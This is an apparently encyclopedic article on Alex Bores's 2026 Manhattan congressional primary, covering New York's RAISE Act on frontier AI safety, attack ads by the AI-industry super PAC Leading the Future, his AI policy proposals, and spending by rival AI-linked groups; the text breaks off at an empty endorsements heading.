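# Alex Bores's 2026 campaign for Congress in Manhattan and artificial intelligence as an election issue

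## The open seat, the candidates and Bores's AI safety law

Micah Lasher, a member of the New York State Assembly, won the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12) on 23 June 2026, beating his Assembly colleague Alex Bores by about four points. Political groups funded by people and companies in the artificial intelligence industry had spent millions of dollars for and against Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law.

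The primary all but decided the race, and Lasher won the seat in the general election on 3 November (Campbell, 2026, *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York*).

### An open seat in a one-party district

NY-12 covers Manhattan from the top of Central Park to Union Square, including the Upper West Side, the Upper East Side and Midtown. Members of the US House of Representatives serve two-year terms with no term limits and seldom lose re-election, so an ambitious local politician mostly has to wait for a retirement. Politicians in Midtown had waited decades, according to City & State's *There's a lot of money* (2026). Jerry Nadler had represented the West Side since the 1990s, and Carolyn Maloney was the East Side's longtime member. New district lines in 2022 put them in the same primary, which Nadler won. His departure therefore opened one seat to politicians from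 both the East and West Sides.

Republicans do not compete seriously in this district, so the Democratic primary, which picks the party's candidate, effectively decided the race. Nadler won in 2024 by 80 percent to 19, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*, and forecasters rated the 2026 general election safe for the Democrats. New York's primaries are closed, so only registered Democrats could vote. There is no runoff, so a candidate in a crowded field can win with well under half the vote, as Lasher did.

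Nadler announced on 2 September 2025 that he would not run again. The evening before, he had told *The New York Times* that watching Joe Biden's abandoned 2024 campaign had persuaded him of "the necessity for generational change in the party" (quoted in PBS NewsHour, *New York Democratic Rep. Jerry Nadler says he won't seek an 18th*, 2025).

Liam Elkind, a 26-year-old from the Upper West Side, had already announced a challenge to Nadler in July (Saltonstall, 2025, *26-Year-Old Upper West Side Native Announces Primary Challenge To Jerry Nadler*). By early January 2026 Elkind had dropped out, and Saltonstall (2026) counted ten Democrats, four Republicans and four independents in the field in *The Race to Replace Longtime UWS Leader Jerry Nadler Is Very Crowded*.

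The field then shrank. Erik Bottcher, a City Council member, had already left in December to run for the state Senate, where he thought he could "do the most good immediately", according to City & State's *Erik Bottcher drops out of House race, will run for state Senate* (2025). Cameron Kasky, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, withdrew in January. He said that a visit to the West Bank had moved him to work on legislation against Israeli settler violence instead. Jewish Insider's *Kasky's NY-12 flameout highlights the limits of social media influence* (2026) pointed out that he had not mentioned his struggles as a candidate.

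Three more of the Democratic candidates from January (Jami Floyd, Matthew Shurka and Alan Pardee) were not among the nine whom City & State listed in April. Eight of those nine were still in the race in June. Candidates in New York must collect voters' signatures to get on the ballot, and rivals may contest those signatures. Lasher's campaign backed a challenge to the petition of the ninth candidate, the entrepreneur Micah Bergdale, and the city's Board of Elections removed him from the ballot, as City & State's *And then there was one Micah* (2026) reported.

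### What the candidates ran on

Of the eight candidates, Lasher, Bores, Jack Schlossberg and George Conway dominated the race. They said themselves that they agreed on most things. All four promised to fight Donald Trump, protect immigrants from deportation, defend abortion access and act on climate change. Lasher, Bores and Schlossberg wanted to abolish Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, according to the candidate guide in Fox 5 NY's *NY-12 congressional race*. Because their policies differed so little, the four competed largely on biography.

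Lasher ran on experience. He had won his seat in the Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, only in 2024, but he had already spent much of his career in government. He had worked for Nadler, Mayor Michael Bloomberg and the state attorney general Eric Schneiderman, and had been Governor Kathy Hochul's policy director. His campaign credited him with a part in state laws on gun control, abortion access and the minimum wage. Nichols (2026) wrote in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* that Lasher's backers would have been happy to see the race as a vote on keeping Nadler's kind of liberal advocacy and careful committee work. Nadler took that view and endorsed him.

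Schlossberg, the only grandson of President John F. Kennedy, had been a political correspondent for *Vogue* and had a large following on social media. He entered the race in November 2025 with a launch video promising to turn the district's "creativity, energy and drive" into power in Washington, according to Fortune's *Jack Schlossberg, JFK's grandson and social media influencer, to run for Congress* (2025). He argued that Democrats had failed at talking to voters and that he could do better. He also proposed a federal tax deduction for renters and pledged to take no money from AI companies.

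Conway had the simplest pitch, his opposition to Trump. A lawyer and former Republican, he had helped found the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump conservatives. He moved to Manhattan from the Washington suburbs, registered as a Democrat and launched his campaign in January 2026 with an advertisement about his feud with the president, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Critic George Conway to Seek Manhattan Congressional Seat* (2026).

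The other four candidates on the ballot were Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher; Laura Dunn, a civil rights attorney; Christopher Diep, a former software engineer; and Patrick Timmins, who had run for Manhattan district attorney in 2025.

Other candidates also raised AI as an issue. Schwalbe wanted an independent AI safety commission, Diep wanted protections for workers affected by AI, and Kasky listed "Fight the AI Oligarchs" among his priorities before he quit the race. Unlike them, Bores had already got an AI law through a legislature and had worked in the industry he proposed to regulate.

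Bores was born in Manhattan in 1990. In 2014 he joined Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for governments and businesses, and his projects there included work on Medicare fraud and the opioid epidemic. He left in 2019 and has said he did so because of the company's contracts with ICE, an account that later became the main target of attack ads against him. He then worked at two smaller technology companies. He holds a master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech. He won his Assembly seat on the Upper East Side in 2022 and took office in January 2023. He liked to say that he was the first Democrat with a computer science degree to win any office in New York State, which he told The Cornell Daily Sun was "10 percent cool and 90 percent horrifying" (*NY Assemblyman Alex Bores '13, Architect of AI Regulation Bill, Mounts Run*, 2025).

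When Bores entered the race in October 2025, he said he was running because of what fast-moving technology was doing to American democracy, and he pointed to Trump's closeness to technology executives. He also said he thought about having to explain to his three-month-old son what the country stood for, and his launch video opened with footage from a baby monitor.

### What the RAISE Act requires

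Bores wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, with state senator Andrew Gounardes. It applies to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few large companies make. Bores told The Cornell Daily Sun that the largest developers had already made public promises about safety, and that the law would make those promises legally binding so that companies would not drop them under competitive pressure.

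Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025. It dealt with disasters and left everyday harms, such as biased hiring software, to other laws. A "critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by an AI model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers had to publish a plan for preventing such harms, with redactions for things like trade secrets. They also had to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

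Governor Hochul then waited almost until the deadline to act on the bill. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that the technology industry lobbied against the bill in those months and that she proposed to scale it back. Her first proposal replaced the bill's text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, a weaker California law that AI developers had already helped to soften, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In her signing message, Hochul justified the changes by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

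Under the deal that followed, Hochul signed the June text with its original thresholds on 19 December 2025, and legislative leaders promised to rewrite it in the new year, as The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explained. She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026. People who refer to the version Hochul signed in December usually mean this agreed rewrite. The law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so nobody voting in June 2026 could judge it by its results.

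The comparison below takes the June bill text from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and the rewritten text from its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025, enacted in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the full set of duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
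| What they publish | A safety and security plan, before release | A safety framework, plus a report on each new model with a summary of its risk assessments |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents to the state | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

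The most important loss is the release ban. Under the June text, the attorney general could have asked a court to block a model as too dangerous. Under the rewrite, a large developer must publish its framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework, but the company decides what risk is acceptable. The smaller fines matter less, since even $30 million is little to a company with billions in revenue.

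The switch from computing costs to revenue also exempted some developers from parts of the law. AI companies can spend enormous sums from investors on training long before they earn much revenue, and Route Fifty noted that the original test would also have covered Chinese developers with lower revenues. Any company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents, whatever its revenue, but the clause on the attorney general's fines names only large developers.

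Bores and Gounardes did win some things back. Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does, but the sponsors restored the 72-hour limit and extended it to cases where a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. They also got a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, with the power to write further rules. The rewrite lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 casualties to more than 50. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". That is fair on deadlines and oversight, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* noted that California, unlike New York, protects whistleblowers at AI companies. Bores was more careful, saying New York had shown that California's law was "merely a first step".

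### State laws or one national rule

The main objection to the RAISE Act, which would apply to almost any state AI law, is that developers offer the same model in all fifty states and would face a patchwork of rules if each state set its own thresholds, deadlines and paperwork. The strictest large state might then end up governing everyone. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as already setting de facto rules for the country while Congress struggled to agree on any. Critics therefore argue that Congress should write one standard and use federal preemption, the power of a national law to override state laws on the same subject.

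Trump took this side. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, warned in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that New York's law could be a prime target.

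Bores wanted Congress to pass a national law like the RAISE Act and said he hoped this would happen during his term. He did not defend fifty sets of state rules as good in themselves. The dispute was more about how strict a national rule should be, and what should apply in the meantime, than about whether to have one. If Congress overrides state laws before agreeing on its own standard, frontier developers could be left with no binding safety rules. That seems a strong reason to keep the state laws until a replacement exists.

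The complaint about a patchwork of state laws also fits the rewritten RAISE Act rather poorly. New York now shares California's revenue threshold, its definition of catastrophic risk and its required safety framework, and the new office may let companies meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equally strict federal standard. Some differences remain, such as the reporting deadline and a disclosure statement that large developers must file every two years. These add work, but for companies of that size it is mostly paperwork. The complaint will be stronger if dozens of other states go on to write laws that do not match.

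### The super PAC's first target

A super PAC brought this argument to NY-12. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but by law they may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with any campaign. The money they spend for or against a candidate, usually on advertising, is called an independent expenditure. Bores had promised to refuse donations from corporate PACs, the ordinary committees that give directly to candidates. That promise could not keep a super PAC out of the race, because a super PAC's money never passes through the campaign.

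Leading the Future is a super PAC network that favors light national rules for AI. Most of its money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Common Dreams reported that within weeks of Bores's launch, the network chose him as the first politician it would try to defeat. Bores replied that its backers were "telling on themselves" if they were scared of being regulated by people who understood their business, and then posted a donation link.

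## The first attack ads and Bores's AI proposals, November 2025 to April 2026

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, before Bores entered the race, and said its backers had committed more than $100 million. Besides Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the backers included Brockman's wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity, according to Scola's Politico Magazine article *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Lonsdale had co-founded Palantir, Bores's former employer, a connection that later became awkward for the group. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also personally gave $12.5 million each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

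Two political operatives run the network: Zac Moffatt, a Republican who founded the consulting firm Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto, a Democrat who was chief of staff to former New York governor Andrew Cuomo. They spend through two affiliates, Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Vlasto also speaks for Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Crypto super PACs spent over $130 million in the 2024 elections and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had been skeptical of the industry, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. AI companies had been less successful in Washington, where they twice failed in 2025 to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

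At its launch the group promised to support "policies that unlock the transformative and economic benefits of AI", according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). Its spokesman Jesse Hunt later told NOTUS that it wanted a "clear, consistent national framework" that would help the United States beat China. A voter could learn from this who should write the rules, but very little about what they would require of a developer.

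Leading the Future had said it would start in California, Illinois, Ohio and New York, where legislators were writing AI bills. Bores had already got the RAISE Act through New York's legislature, and he was now running in a district with many journalists. On 17 November 2025 the group named him its first target, describing the act as part of a "patchwork" of badly informed state laws that would hold the country back in AI and help China. By Bores's account, it promised three weeks later to spend at least $10 million against him. Governor Hochul had still not decided whether to sign the bill.

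### From the RAISE Act to Palantir

The first ad, a 42-second spot that Think Big released in December, was about AI. Over ominous music, it attacked the RAISE Act as a "chaotic patchwork" that would stifle innovation and put New Yorkers out of work without making anyone safer. It also showed Sam Bankman-Fried, the imprisoned crypto executive, in an orange jumpsuit. Bankman-Fried had been a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that uses data to decide how to do the most good. Some of its members think AI could threaten human survival. Bores had a weak link to the movement, having co-hosted a fundraiser for Hochul that some effective altruists attended. Vlasto told Scola that the aim was to present Bores as an "outlier" from a "doomer" world, outside the sensible bipartisan middle.

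Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on this ad, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). At the same time, Leading the Future spent more than $700,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas who promised to ensure American dominance in AI. Bores later told Saltonstall, in *Meet the UES Candidate Running to Represent Both the UES and UWS* (2026), that the first ads against him were really meant to persuade Hochul not to sign his bill. The small budget and the date fit his explanation fairly well. The primary was six months away, but Hochul had to act on the bill that month.

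After Hochul signed the bill, the next ad was about ICE rather than AI. In late January 2026, Think Big began running a 30-second spot on television and online claiming that Bores had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE". Federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the Democrats in the race wanted to abolish ICE. "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue," Vlasto told Scola. Think Big first reported spending $326,000 on the ad. By 12 February the figure had reached $1 million, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*.

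A third attack followed on social media at the start of February, over donations to Bores from Palantir employees. Bores had already said that the company's current staff gave him $15,200 on his first day as a candidate, just over 1 percent of the $1.2 million he raised that day. Mailers to voters called him an "expert in hypocrisy". The group had spent about $1.3 million against him by mid-February.

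Before the ads appeared, Bores told Scola that the group would not attack him on AI "because they're in the wrong", and that he expected it to pick a more prominent issue. He had reason to think an attack over AI would fail, since 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act in a June 2025 poll, as Janssen (2026) noted in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*.

### What Bores did at Palantir

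Bores helped lead Palantir's business with the federal government during his last year and a half at the company, which he left in March 2019. He says he never worked on the ICE contract and objected to it inside the company. His campaign said he had refused a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract he was working on. His lawyers demanded in a letter that Think Big stop making "false and defamatory statements", but Think Big kept the ad running.

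In 2022, Bores said he had quit Palantir "when they made the decision to renew" its ICE contract without safeguards he had recommended. But ICE renewed the contract in August 2019, five months after he left, as City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) pointed out. His spokeswoman, Alyssa Cass, said he had expected the renewal. Palantir had worked with ICE since before he joined, and in 2017 The Intercept reported that the agency's deportation officers were using the company's software. Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) reported a personal complaint against him and conflicting accounts of why he left, which Bores disputed.

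The ad still claimed more than the public evidence supports. City & State showed that Bores's time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract, but it cited no evidence that he had built or sold anything for the agency. The ad could fairly have said that he held a senior job in the company's federal business and stayed for well over a year after the deportation work became public, which might have hurt him in this district anyway.

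Critics found it absurd that a group with Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale among its donors was attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir. In a statement carried by KEYT, Bores said the group's backers had "profited off of" the ICE contract and were using the money to lie about him. In Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*, five current and former Palantir employees said they saw the group's campaign as opportunistic.

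Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big, which paid for the ads. City & State called this a technical distinction. It is accurate, but the two affiliates belong to one network, and Vlasto worked for both the network and Think Big. Lonsdale's donation doesn't affect whether the ad was accurate, but it makes it hard to believe that the network opposed Bores because of his work at Palantir. Vlasto hardly claimed that it did. He told Scola that in any race the group entered, it would run "the campaign that's most effective".

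### A warning to other legislators

Bores and his allies thought the $10 million effort to keep him out of one of the House's 435 seats was meant to send a message to other politicians. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, gave Scola the clearest version of this theory. He said the first ad showed legislators that regulating AI would get them into trouble with Leading the Future, and the second showed them how bad the trouble could get. On this view, the group did not need Bores to lose, as long as it scared off others.

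Cass told Janssen that the group wanted members of Congress to expect "complete political destruction" if they regulated AI. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, used the same argument to ask for support, saying that future politicians would be less likely to pass AI rules if the industry defeated Bores.

Leading the Future described its purpose differently. Vlasto said Bores "just happened to be first", according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training. A spokesperson told Janssen that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" and that the group was opposing a spending war that "Anthropic and its allies" had started. The dates do not support the claim that Anthropic and its allies started it. Leading the Future named Bores in November and was running ads against him by December. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, did not announce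 its $20 million gift to Public First, the rival network, until February, and Public First's first ad for Bores came days later.

The group can argue more convincingly that it doesn't oppose AI regulation in general. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 it endorsed three more Democrats running for the House, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, all of whom had said that AI needs regulation. So a politician could call for AI rules and still get the group's money. But the group could still be trying to deter people from passing state laws that bind the largest developers.

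The group announced its target and its budget months before the vote, which supports the deterrence theory. If it had only wanted Bores to lose, it had little reason to give him publicity. Vlasto had also seen the same method work for crypto. The main reason for caution is that the theory was useful to Bores, who could cite it when asking for money. He wrote that the group's founders had said publicly they wanted to "make an example" of him, but that phrase comes from his side. The group probably wanted both deterrence and Bores's defeat.

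Other legislators were watching. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative in an informal group of about 20 tech-focused legislators, told Scola that the pressure was "terrifying" but had also made them want to help each other.

### Turning the attacks into a campaign

Bores admitted that the announcement rattled him at first. He then said he was forwarding the group's threats to his constituents, and in November he told *Wired* that he wanted to thank the group "for their partnership in raising up the issue" of AI regulation.

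The attention helped Bores in a crowded field. He "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" when the group went after him, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cited a claim that he had been polling in single digits. Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google and Facebook, agreed that the attack had lifted Bores above the field, but warned that it would still be a net loss if the group spent $2 million on ads against him and he lost.

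The effect on his fundraising is easier to overstate. His campaign raised $2.2 million in 2025, more than half of it on the campaign's first day in October, weeks before Leading the Future named him as a target. Donors affiliated with AI safety groups gave about $420,000 and employees of major AI labs gave another $364,000, together more than a third of the total. Many of these donors presumably already knew of him from the RAISE Act.

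Bores was still using the attacks a week before the vote. In *Alex Bores*, an essay for *The Nation* on 16 June 2026, he called the group's spending "a credential" and compared himself to Franklin Roosevelt, who had said in 1936 that he welcomed the hatred of the rich (Bores, 2026). He argued that a win would show other politicians that they could run on AI and win despite such spending. By the same reasoning, a loss would discourage them from raising the issue.

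### The AI plan for Congress

On 12 February 2026, with the Palantir ad on the air, Bores published a national AI plan with eight sections and 43 sub-points. Axios and *Bores' eight-point AI plan* (2026) described its main proposals:

- **Children:** age checks and parental consent for AI tools, safety requirements for chatbots, guidelines on AI in education, and a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.
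- **Privacy:** a national data privacy law, with consumer rights over AI and personal data.
- **Deepfakes:** penalties for people who make or spread malicious fake images, audio or video.
- **Data centers:** protection for residents against higher utility rates, a requirement that private companies pay for upgrades to the electricity grid, and less red tape for centers that use renewable energy and cover those costs.
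- **Jobs:** company reports on jobs changed or lost because of AI, tax incentives for retraining, and an "AI dividend" for the public.
- **Frontier AI:** independent safety tests of powerful models, mandatory reports of cybersecurity incidents, and common standards with allied countries to prevent an arms race.

Particle.news's *Bores Unveils Eight-Point National AI Plan in High-Profile NY-12 Race* also listed confidential disclosures to regulators and accountability for AI systems that cause demonstrable harm.

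Most of Bores's proposals went well beyond the RAISE Act, which deals only with catastrophes. The frontier section also addressed catastrophes, but with stronger measures than the act. Bores had dropped a requirement for outside audits from the act while trying to win over the industry, and the section's call for independent testing would bring much of that idea back at the national level. Independent testing matters because a developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result.

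Bores told Axios that some people on the right wanted to "let it rip" while some on the left wanted to put the genie back in the bottle, and that most Americans wanted guardrails but didn't know which ones. His plan's data center section aims for a middle position, since it would speed up construction under certain conditions. However, he later co-sponsored a state bill that would impose a one-year moratorium on new data centers. On the plan's chances, Axios noted that Congress had failed for more than a decade to pass a privacy law.

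### The AI dividend

Bores returned to the dividend on 20 April with a separate policy memo, which he gave first to Axios. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* quoted his team's description of the dividend as a "direct payment program", which would start only if AI "meaningfully displaces American workers". Bores compared it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. He argued that AI companies were openly saying they meant to replace all human labor, so the government should take them at their word and prepare.

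The money would come from three sources. The first was a "token tax", a modest tax on AI use. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token.) The government would also take a stake in frontier AI companies and change the tax code to weaken incentives to invest in AI "when it leads to less work". Americans would receive direct payments, and the rest would go to job training, education and government oversight of AI.

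Axios' account of the memo gives no measure of "meaningful" displacement, no size for the payments and no tax rate. It also does not specify whether every American would be paid, or only those who had lost work, or how the government would acquire its shares. The job-loss reports in the February plan could supply some of the data for a trigger, but companies would have to judge which layoffs AI had caused, and might prefer to attribute them to other causes.

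The insurance comparison also has a problem, because people pay premiums before a loss occurs. If the token tax begins only after mass layoffs, the program will have no reserve when the first payments are due. Starting the tax earlier would be closer to insurance, but people would then be paying for a disaster that may never come. Bores's own argument supports the earlier start, because he said the chance to act would close once wealth and power had become concentrated.

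The funding sources also differ in who would pay. A token tax would fall at least partly on customers, including small businesses, whereas public ownership would pay out when AI companies did well. Ownership seems to fit better with the memo's claim that Americans "have a stake in those gains". The change to the tax code is the hardest to reconcile with the memo's promise that the dividend was "not a punishment for innovation", because the change was meant to discourage some investment in AI.

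### Who made AI the center of the race

Bores campaigned on several issues besides AI. Asked in November how large a part AI played in his campaign, he told Tech Brew (2025) "a lot", but he also listed infrastructure, the minimum wage, health care and education. In February he told Saltonstall that his first priority in Congress would be a package of anti-corruption laws. Four days before the primary, The Nation (2026) wrote that he was in many senses still running a conventional progressive campaign, with strong support from organized labor.

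Still, he had chosen AI as a subject well before Leading the Future existed. He had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and he opened his campaign by talking about technology and democracy. But he had no way to make the rest of the district and the national press care about AI until November, when Leading the Future named him its enemy and committed a very large sum of money to opposing him.

After January, Leading the Future and Bores nearly switched roles. The group's ads in New York were about ICE and Palantir, while Bores published his AI plan and then his dividend proposal, and told voters whenever he could who was paying for the ads. By February, NBC News' *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war* called AI the issue that defined his campaign. Leading the Future was mostly responsible for making it a national story, but Bores kept it going because it was his strongest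 campaign story.

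## Outside money, endorsements and rivals' arguments before the primary

Outside money for Bores started small. In February 2026, while the ads about ICE were still running, Jobs and Democracy PAC put $450,000 into the race. Think Big had already spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC is the Democratic arm of Public First, a network that favors stronger AI safeguards. By the end of March, the PAC had spent nearly $470,000 on Bores, less than a third of what it had spent on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By primary day, groups supporting Bores had spent about $19 million, more than twice what Think Big spent attacking him.

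### Who paid for the ads supporting Bores

Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, co-founded Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network. It does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, the researcher Molly White's project on tech money in politics. It works with three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. A week after the primary, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

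Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has also invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million and launched his own super PAC, You Can Push Back. He said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). He evidently meant Leading the Future, which is not part of OpenAI.

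Dream NYC was a smaller super PAC that spent only on Bores. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, gave $290,000 of the roughly $400,000 it had raised by the end of March, and Dylan Mavrides of the trading firm Jane Street gave another $100,000.

The Guardrails Alliance launched five days before the vote with $5 million from tech employees, labor unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech's $100M war chest* (2026). Its first purchase was two videos about the AI billionaires trying to stop Bores. Wimbish, writing in The American Prospect, put the cost at $250,000, while Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* (2026) lists two payments totaling $285,000.

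Most of the money for Bores came very late. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) put its spending in support of him at $3.9 million as of 10 June. The PAC's final total was $15 million, so it reported nearly three-quarters of it after 10 June. It bought television, digital and newspaper ads, and a billboard truck for $3,330. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) put its spending against Bores at $6.5 million as of the same date.

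By early March, Leading the Future's network had outspent the other side by about three to one, so Bores could fairly describe himself then as a candidate under attack from big money. By 4 June, the groups supporting him had reported spending $5.5 million, more than Think Big's $4.2 million, and their lead grew much larger in the last two weeks.

### The totals

The figures below for Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big run to 1 December 2026. They come from the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, compiles from super PACs' spending reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Dream NYC's figure is its total spending for all purposes, from its own FEC report (Dream NYC, 2026). The figure for You Can Push Back is Transformer's count to 4 June plus two later payments that Citation Needed lists.

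| Group | Main known donors | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action, Public First PAC | For Bores | $15.03 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | For Bores | At least $1.98 million |
| Dream NYC | Daniel Ziegler, Dylan Mavrides | For Bores | $1.1 million by 3 June |
| Guardrails Alliance | Tech employees, unions, parents | For Bores | $285,000 |
| Think Big | Leading the Future, Ron Conway | Against Bores | $8.16 million |
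| Bloomberg's super PAC | Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | About $10 million (contribution) |

The four groups supporting Bores reported spending a total of about $18.4 million in the filings above. Published counts put the final figure at about $19.3 million, and the difference is probably June spending by Dream NYC and You Can Push Back. Larsen promised about $3.5 million, but the filings account for only about $2 million of it. Leading the Future promised to spend at least $10 million against Bores but reported $8.16 million.

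Published totals for the race range from $15 million to over $40 million, partly because they count different groups. Just before the vote, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story, put spending by groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $15 million. An updated version at WYSU (2026) raised this to more than $23 million, which matches the combined total for Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big. Rogelberg's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* reported $19 million spent for Bores and $8 million against him, evidently including the smaller groups too.

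Bloomberg's contribution brings the $27 million to about $37 million. The eight candidates' own campaigns had spent another $12.5 million by 3 June, so any total that includes much of that money will exceed $40 million.

Late and corrected filings also changed the totals. In Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), its treasurer promised better procedures after the FEC raised concerns about late spending reports. He also explained that the committee's quarterly report still listed a digital ad purchase at full price, even though the vendor had refunded all of it.

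### Was it a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic?

National newspapers described the race as a proxy fight between AI companies. Nichols noted that *The New York Times* called it an "AI Proxy Fight" and *The Wall Street Journal* called it "a Bitter AI War". In Rogelberg's headline, the two companies were waging it themselves. Each company was linked to the money less directly than that, and in a different way.

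The main donors to the Leading the Future network were Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. OpenAI itself did not fund the network. Think Big got almost all of its money from Leading the Future, and another $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway.

Anthropic gave $20 million in corporate money to Public First Action, a nonprofit rather than a super PAC, and said the group could not use it for federal election activity. Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy PAC $15.4 million. If the nonprofit respected the condition, that money came from other donors. Carson told Brown and colleagues that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic contributed. But the condition matters less than it might seem, because a group that can pay for its other work with Anthropic's money has more left over for elections.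 The group can also keep its donors secret, so outsiders can't trace which dollars went where.

People at Anthropic were more clearly connected to the ads than the company was. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That committee raised about $3.4 million between April and June, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and gave $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Ziegler's gifts to Dream NYC and Larsen's investment in Anthropic add to the impression that people around the company wanted Bores to win.

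But the same committee also took money from employees of Google and OpenAI. Transformer counted 21 contributions totaling $57,500 from OpenAI employees to Bores's own campaign, and 56 totaling $186,000 from Anthropic employees.

Leading the Future described the race as Anthropic's project. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" had spent millions to send Bores to Congress, as he had predicted. Carson disagreed, telling Brown and colleagues, "It's two philosophical movements fighting it out," though he admitted that both had wealthy supporters. White told Michigan Public that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the companies and their different approaches to AI safety.

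Carson and White both have a point, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers and staff and disagree about regulation. "Proxy battle" is a reasonable name for a fight between two factions of the AI industry, one close to Anthropic and the other including OpenAI's president. The term is wrong if it means both companies paid for the ads. It also leaves out the unions that supported Bores, and Bloomberg, whose $10 million for Lasher was more than Think Big spent in the whole race.

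### Endorsements

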